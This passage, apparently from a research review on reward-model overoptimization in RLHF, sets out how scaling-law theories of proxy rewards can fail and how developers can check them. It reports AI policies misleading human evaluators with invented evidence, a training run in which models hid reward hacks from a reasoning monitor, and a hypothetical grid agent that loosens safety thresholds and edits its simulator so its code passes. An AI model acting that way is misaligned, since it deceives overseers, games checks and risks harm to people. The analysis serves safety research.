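Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. On QuALITY, the trained policies invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. On APPS, they wrote tangled programs that were hard to read, and some wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. A gold model trained on the evaluators' approvals would have shown a clear gain. A proxy trained on the same people's choices could have given similar scores, and both models' curves could have matched the Gaussian formula even though correctness barely improved.

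A later investigation casts doubt on how typical these results are. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that training had cut the QuALITY passages so short that 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passage, so they could reward a plausible argument but could not check it. About a third of the programming prompts were also cut short.

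Chandna and colleagues reran the QuALITY experiment with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched to Llama 3.1 and let the policy reason before answering. PPO then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they limited access to the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the proxy reward rose. Most of the improvement in accuracy therefore came from access to the passage.

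Wen and colleagues said they limited the information intentionally, because people with little time cannot check long documents either. That fairly describes some human feedback, but the original paper did not mention these restrictions and presented its set-up as standard practice.

The human measurements still show that people can become worse at judging a policy after optimization, but not how often this happens when the reward model has the information it needs to recognize a correct answer. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the wrong answers that remained at 72% accuracy were more or less convincing than before. They also did not test the other two settings.

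On any task with some known answers, a developer can run the same check by having people judge wrong answers from before and after training. With 100 wrong answers from each policy, the difference in false-positive rates has a standard error of about 7 points, which is small enough to detect the increases in the table. The developer should also give the annotators and the reward model the documents they need, since a task-specific reward model that was not given the passage was bound to reward persuasion.

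### Policies that adapt to their grader

Gao and colleagues warned that their scaling laws might not hold once policies could manipulate the reward model. They did not think the models in their experiments were capable enough to do this, and they advised caution in extrapolating the results to more capable models.

A recent case shows how a policy can adapt to what its grader penalizes. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Terms associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that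 the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the signs in the solutions track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent hacks rose from 11 to 46. Someone who only searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have seen what looked like a large improvement. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

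The penalty applied to hacks that the model wrote about, so training favoured the silent ones. This can happen without a policy that plans to deceive anyone. Under an exponential tilt, a penalty of about 1.5 times the temperature on openly discussed hacks would raise the silent share from 11.2% to 36.4%. The simplified theory could therefore have predicted this shift if someone had included the penalty in the reward and measured the silent hacks at the start.

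Gao and colleagues were concerned about a failure that is harder to predict, in which a policy learns a new way to fool its grader during training. The starting policy practically never gave such responses, so measurements of its responses, which supply most of the numbers in the theory, would miss the failure. Google's run is not clear evidence of this, because silent hacks were already present at the start.

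There are signs that models have some of the necessary abilities. Citing figures from Google's report, Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro still scores higher than any current model on CoTControl, a benchmark of how well models can control their written reasoning. Nobody noticed this when Google released the model because the benchmark did not yet exist. A model that can control its reasoning does not necessarily use that ability to hide anything, but the ability makes its reasoning less reliable as evidence.

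To detect this kind of adaptation, a developer needs a measure of behaviour that training did not reward or penalize. Google could see the rise in silent hacking because it examined the solutions as well as the reasoning. Dragan and Popa cite the run as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

### Adding a capable agent to the theory

Theorists can reply that these omissions are not permanent, since newer models already include some of what was left out. Gauthier and colleagues add retraining, and Marklund and colleagues add an agent capable enough to find the outcome with the highest proxy reward.

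One example is a coding agent that maintains software for an electricity grid. Its proxy reward depends on the number of power outages and whether its code passes tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that the code still passes. This increases its proxy reward but also the risk of a major blackout.

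The main theorem gives a minimum number of bits of information that the proxy must contain about the true reward:

bits ≥ (1/p) · [ v·log₂(v/q) + (1 − v)·log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q)) ]

Here v is the lowest acceptable average reward. The number q is the average true reward from optimizing an objective unrelated to human preferences, plus half its standard deviation. The *attainability* p is the greatest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one specific outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face.

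The factor 1/p appears because the designers do not know which outcomes will be attainable. Suppose the outcomes fall into a million groups, and only one group turns out to be attainable. The agent will choose the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward, so the proxy has to rank a good outcome highest in nearly every group. With v = 0.5 and q = 0.01, the expression in brackets is 2.3 bits, so the total for a million groups is 2.3 million bits. A dataset of 300,000 comparisons contains at most 300,000 bits, about an eighth of that.

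The result depends heavily on assuming that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that one blackout is bad gives no information about another. Real reward models do generalize, as they did in Aouad and colleagues' experiment. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version in which all outcomes in a known category have the same reward, and p becomes the chance of reaching the category. They argue that p would still be tiny, but they assume that an agent can attain either every outcome in a category or none of them. If a category were as broad as "the grid keeps running safely", a capable agent could nearly always reach some outcome in it. p would then be close to 1, and the minimum in the example would fall to 2.3 bits.

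The theorem also assumes that the agent fully maximizes a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that current systems, which developers usually stop training early and deploy with frozen parameters, do not explicitly maximize such an objective. They leave open when these systems are safe. Their result on limiting capabilities uses a KL penalty toward the best policies available without any information. They prove that some combination of proxy and penalty strength improves on those policies, but they do not show how a developer could find that combination.

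Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the objective as the agent acts, so that designers don't have to specify everything in advance. That would bring back the feedback loop that Gauthier and colleagues study. Neither theory covers a highly capable agent whose reward model keeps learning from the agent's own behaviour.

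## Checking whether a theoretical result applies to a training run

No theorem's assumptions hold exactly in a real training run, so a developer has to find out whether the ones that fail affect the decision at hand. They can write down what the result predicts, measure how closely its assumptions hold, forecast the effect of stronger optimization before testing it, and have people judge a sample of the outcomes.

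### Stating the prediction

A result can predict a direction, a growth rate, a constant or a threshold, and different evidence counts against each.

| Kind of prediction | Example | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | With independent Gaussian error, more optimization never lowers true reward | A fall larger than sampling error |
| Growth rate | Under exponential tilting, the gain grows with the square root of the KL divergence | A ratio of gain to √KL that drifts as optimization increases |
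| Constant | With a correlation of 0.7, best-of-16 gains 1.24 standard deviations | A measured gain outside the margin of error |
| Threshold | Reward models do little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons | Clear improvement well below that number |

Some of a model's predictions can hold even when others fail. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that best-of-n never lowers true reward if the error is independent and log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of its density never curves upward. Gaussian error is log-concave, and so is Laplace error, whose tails are exponential. If true reward has an upper limit, the gain under Laplace error levels off below that limit, so the constants from a Gaussian model would be badly wrong, but the predicted direction would still be right. A developer who only needs to know the direction in which true reward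 changes can therefore focus on checking independence and the tail, without testing whether the error is exactly Gaussian.

### Measuring the assumptions

One pool of labelled responses supplies most of the measurements. The developer draws K responses to each of several hundred prompts, scores them with the reward model and obtains a true reward for each, from an answer key, a gold model or people. For each prompt, rank 1 is the lowest proxy score and rank K the highest. If r̄ⱼ is the average true reward at rank j, then

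average true reward under best-of-n = Σ r̄ⱼ · C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(K, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that the response at rank j is the best of n drawn from the pool. With K = 64 and n = 16, the top response has a weight of 25% and the next one 19%. As Gui and colleagues point out, the same labels therefore give the whole curve up to n = K.

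The developer should calculate the correlation between proxy and true reward within each prompt and then average, since best-of-n cannot use differences between prompts.

The developer can check whether the error depends on quality by grouping responses by true reward and comparing the spread of proxy scores in each group. Suppose errors are Gaussian, good responses have a true reward of 1 and an error standard deviation of 0.5, and bad responses have a true reward of −1 and an error standard deviation of 1.5. The reward model ranks a good response above a bad one 90% of the time. Both kinds are equally likely to score above 2, but a bad response is about 120 times as likely as a good one to score above 3. Gui and colleagues prove that when errors are widest on poor responses, even Gaussian noise can make best-of-n worse than random choice once n is large enough. Ranking accuracy was still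 83% in one of their simulated failures.

The tail of the scores matters too, but a developer can't judge it from the scores alone. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers and tried to predict where a limit on n would help. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, predictions based on the spread of the top scores rated 0.36. Predictions based on the average true reward of the top eighth of responses rated 0.98, and those based on ordinary ranking accuracy rated 0.97. A developer who has measured accuracy on the policy's own responses therefore already has much of the information needed to tell whether a limit would help. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats best-of-n as a contest between the highest score among correct responses and the highest among incorrect ones, which is a good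 reason to plot the scores of the two groups separately.

The developer also needs to know how much the selected responses differ from the reward model's training data. One measure is the prediction error that Yu and colleagues use as a penalty, and a simpler check is to compare lengths and formats. The format of the reward model's input can also matter. When Gui and colleagues gave one reward model answers to mathematics problems without the questions, the best n fell from 64 to 4, and accuracy dropped by 6 percentage points between n = 4 and n = 256. When they kept the usual chat layout and masked the question, accuracy peaked at n = 96 and the later drop was within sampling error. Much of the harm may therefore have come from the altered layout rather than the missing question.

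### Forecasting before measuring

Gao and colleagues tested their best-of-n formula far beyond the range of the data they had used to choose it. A developer can do the same on a smaller scale by fitting the formula at n = 4 and n = 16, then writing down a forecast for n = 64 before measuring the result. The test should include at least two rival forecasts, and it is most useful where they differ by more than the sampling error. In reinforcement learning, saved checkpoints take the place of values of n.

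Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, compared rival forecasts in this way. They used at most 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability of a harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. One method fitted a normal distribution to transformed probabilities for all the prompts, while the other fitted a line to only the ten highest. The first underestimated the risk 72% of the time and the second 34%. Typical prompts were a poor guide to the worst ones. A correlation depends largely on typical responses, so it may be an equally poor guide to the responses that hard optimization selects.

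The prompts used to choose a limit on n in best-of-n sampling cannot also show that the limit works, because it may have done well on them by chance. Gui and colleagues chose each limit using half the prompts and tested it on the other half. Compared with best-of-32, the limits raised accuracy by 9 percentage points in the six cases where the top-scoring responses were worse than average, and by less than 1 point over all 65 cases.

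A forecast of best-of-n results from a pool of sampled responses is unsafe when n is much larger than the pool. A defect confined to the top-scoring fraction δ of responses can change the average reward under best-of-n by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ of the full reward range. For a defect in the top 0.1%, this limit is 6% of the range at n = 64 and 63% at n = 1,000.

Practitioners also need human labels, because scores from a gold model cannot show where it disagrees with people. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, people judged summaries at increasing levels of optimization. Quality rose and then fell, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that nearly all known earlier studies relied on synthetic settings, and its own "realistic"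 test used GPT-4o in place of people.

A spot check costs far less than measuring a full curve. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports a cost of $242 for human judgements of one model on 805 instructions. If people compare the responses selected at two values of n on 400 prompts, the standard error of the preference rate is 2.5 percentage points.

### A fictional example

A fictional team draws 64 responses to each of 400 prompts, obtains gold scores for all of them, and measures a correlation of 0.7 between proxy and true reward. The Gaussian model multiplies this correlation by the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, so it predicts gains of 0.72, 1.24 and 1.64 standard deviations at n = 4, 16 and 64. The team observes gains of 0.70, 1.15 and 1.20, each with a standard error of about 0.04.

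The gain at n = 4 agrees with the prediction, and the gain at n = 16 is about two standard errors below it. At n = 64 the shortfall is 0.44, or 11 standard errors. A wrong value for the correlation cannot explain this, because it would lower every gain by the same fraction, and the observed gains are 97%, 93% and 73% of the predicted ones.

The team had also fitted two other formulas to the results at n = 4 and n = 16. A straight line in log n predicted 1.60 at n = 64, and the best-of-n formula from Gao and colleagues predicted 1.47. Each forecast has a standard error of about 0.1, because extrapolating from two points magnifies their errors. Both forecasts are too high, though the second is too high by only a little over two standard errors.

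The shortfall shows that the Gaussian relationship breaks down among the highest-scoring responses. Best-of-64 returns a response scoring in the top 1% in 47% of cases, compared with 15% for best-of-16. We cannot tell from the shortfall what is wrong with those responses, because in each of the three possible defects below, true reward follows the Gaussian model except at the highest scores.

| Possible defect | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 | n = 256 |
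|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Gaussian model) | 0.72 | 1.24 | 1.64 | 1.98 |
| True reward levels off at 1.21 in the top 4% | 0.67 | 1.07 | 1.20 | 1.21 |
| Top 1% of responses average 0.97 | 0.69 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.02 |
| Top 0.1% of responses average −4.7 | 0.69 | 1.12 | 1.20 | 0.37 |
| Observed | 0.70 | 1.15 | 1.20 | Not measured |

All three defects fit the measurements to within about two standard errors, and none changes the overall correlation by more than about 0.03. The team also cannot tell whether true reward has peaked. With either of the last two defects, the peak is between n = 40 and n = 50. If true reward levels off, there is no peak, and the reward model may not be the cause, since the policy may be unable to produce better answers.

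The team can check that last possibility without new labels by selecting the best of 64 responses by gold score. If that gain is also close to 1.2, the policy is limiting the gain. If it is much larger, the team should draw 256 responses to each prompt, score them all with the proxy and obtain gold scores for only the 400 winners. The expected gains under the three defects are 1.21, 1.02 and 0.37, far enough apart to distinguish.

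The team should also read the winners, compare the spread of scores on good and bad responses, and ask people to choose between the winners at n = 16 and n = 64. Until it has those results, n = 16 is the sensible setting, because it uses a quarter as many samples and gives up only about 0.05.

### Drawing conclusions from an unrealistic model

In *Credible Worlds* (2000), the economist Robert Sugden considers how a model with false assumptions can support a claim about the world. One of his examples is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which coins of two kinds sit on a checkerboard and move when too few of their neighbours match them. Even mild preferences separate the two kinds sharply. Strictly, this result applies only to checkerboards, and Sugden argues that only induction can extend it to cities. He argues that this step is safer when the result survives changes to the assumptions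 and when the model describes a world that could exist.

He distinguishes three inferences that people draw from such models, and each needs a different check in reward learning. To *predict* that true reward will fall because errors are heavy-tailed, a developer has to measure the tail. *Abduction* infers a cause from an observed effect. The fictional team would be using it if it concluded from the shortfall that its errors are heavy-tailed. That conclusion would be weak because, as the table shows, several defects produce the same numbers.

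To attribute a fall to heavy-tailed errors, the developer should change the suspected cause and see whether the effect goes away. Gui and colleagues did this when they masked the question but kept the chat layout. Observing both the errors and the fall is not enough, since something else may have caused the fall.

Sugden admits that he has no complete account of what makes a model credible. Economists can seldom rerun events in a city with one condition changed, but developers can rerun the selection on the same pool that way, so they can often do without a complete account.

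### Common misreadings

Researchers have often treated an upper bound as a prediction. Beirami and colleagues cite six papers that gave log n − (n − 1)/n as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n. They prove that this formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the starting policy's most likely response. At n = 64, the error is at most about 0.1 nats if no response has a probability above 1 in 80,000. At n = 1,000, the same guarantee requires that no response have a probability above 1 in 20 million, and many short factual answers are far more likely than that. The square-root bound on reward can be misread in the same way. At n = 64, it allows a gain of 2.52 standard deviations, more than twice what the fictional team observed.

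A curve that fits well over a narrow range may not hold outside it. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined data on how well pretraining loss predicts performance on particular tasks in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. A linear trend fitted closely in only 39% of cases, and apparently harmless changes to the set-up could alter the trend completely. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a more dependable link between loss and capability, but it holds only if the pretraining data stays the same. A fitted gold-reward curve may likewise hold only for the prompts, starting policy and reward model used to produce it. Different formulas can also fit the same data almost equally well, as √log M and log M did for Aouad and colleagues.

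Asymptotic rates leave out constants and smaller terms that can matter a lot at practical sizes. The expected maximum of n standard normal draws approaches √(2·log n), but at n = 4 this expression gives 1.67, while the true value is 1.03. At n = 64 it is still 23% too high. With this expression, the fictional team would have predicted gains of 1.17, 1.65 and 2.02.

Aouad and colleagues come close to this misreading when they advise developers to let the divergence budget grow like log(pM). With clean labels, their proof for finite datasets multiplies the square-root rate by a constant of at most 0.094. For 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the gain it guarantees is therefore at most 0.24 standard deviations, compared with the 3.2 that their construction achieves.

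An asymptotic effect can also appear only at values of n too large to use in practice. Under Gui and colleagues' theory, true reward must eventually return to its starting value when the error distribution has a tail only slightly heavier than a Gaussian's (Student-t with 30 degrees of freedom). In their simulations with this distribution, true reward was still rising at n = 512.

Results measured with a gold model may not hold for people, even when the gold model agrees with people about as often as they agree with one another. Dubois and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to act as an annotator, and it matched the majority of human annotators 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another human. Win rates rose and then fell with more optimization when people supplied both the training labels and the final judgements, but did not fall when GPT-4 supplied both. Best-of-1,024 also looked much better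 than PPO with GPT-4 in both roles. With people in both roles, PPO did better, winning 55% of comparisons with a reference model, against 51% for best-of-1,024.

Dubois and colleagues suspect that the difference arose partly because GPT-4's judgements varied much less than people's, and inconsistent labels make a worse reward model. When they used 13 different simulated annotators and flipped a quarter of the training labels at random, the fall reappeared. A developer who uses a gold model to decide when to stop training should therefore check that its labels are about as inconsistent as those of the people it replaces.
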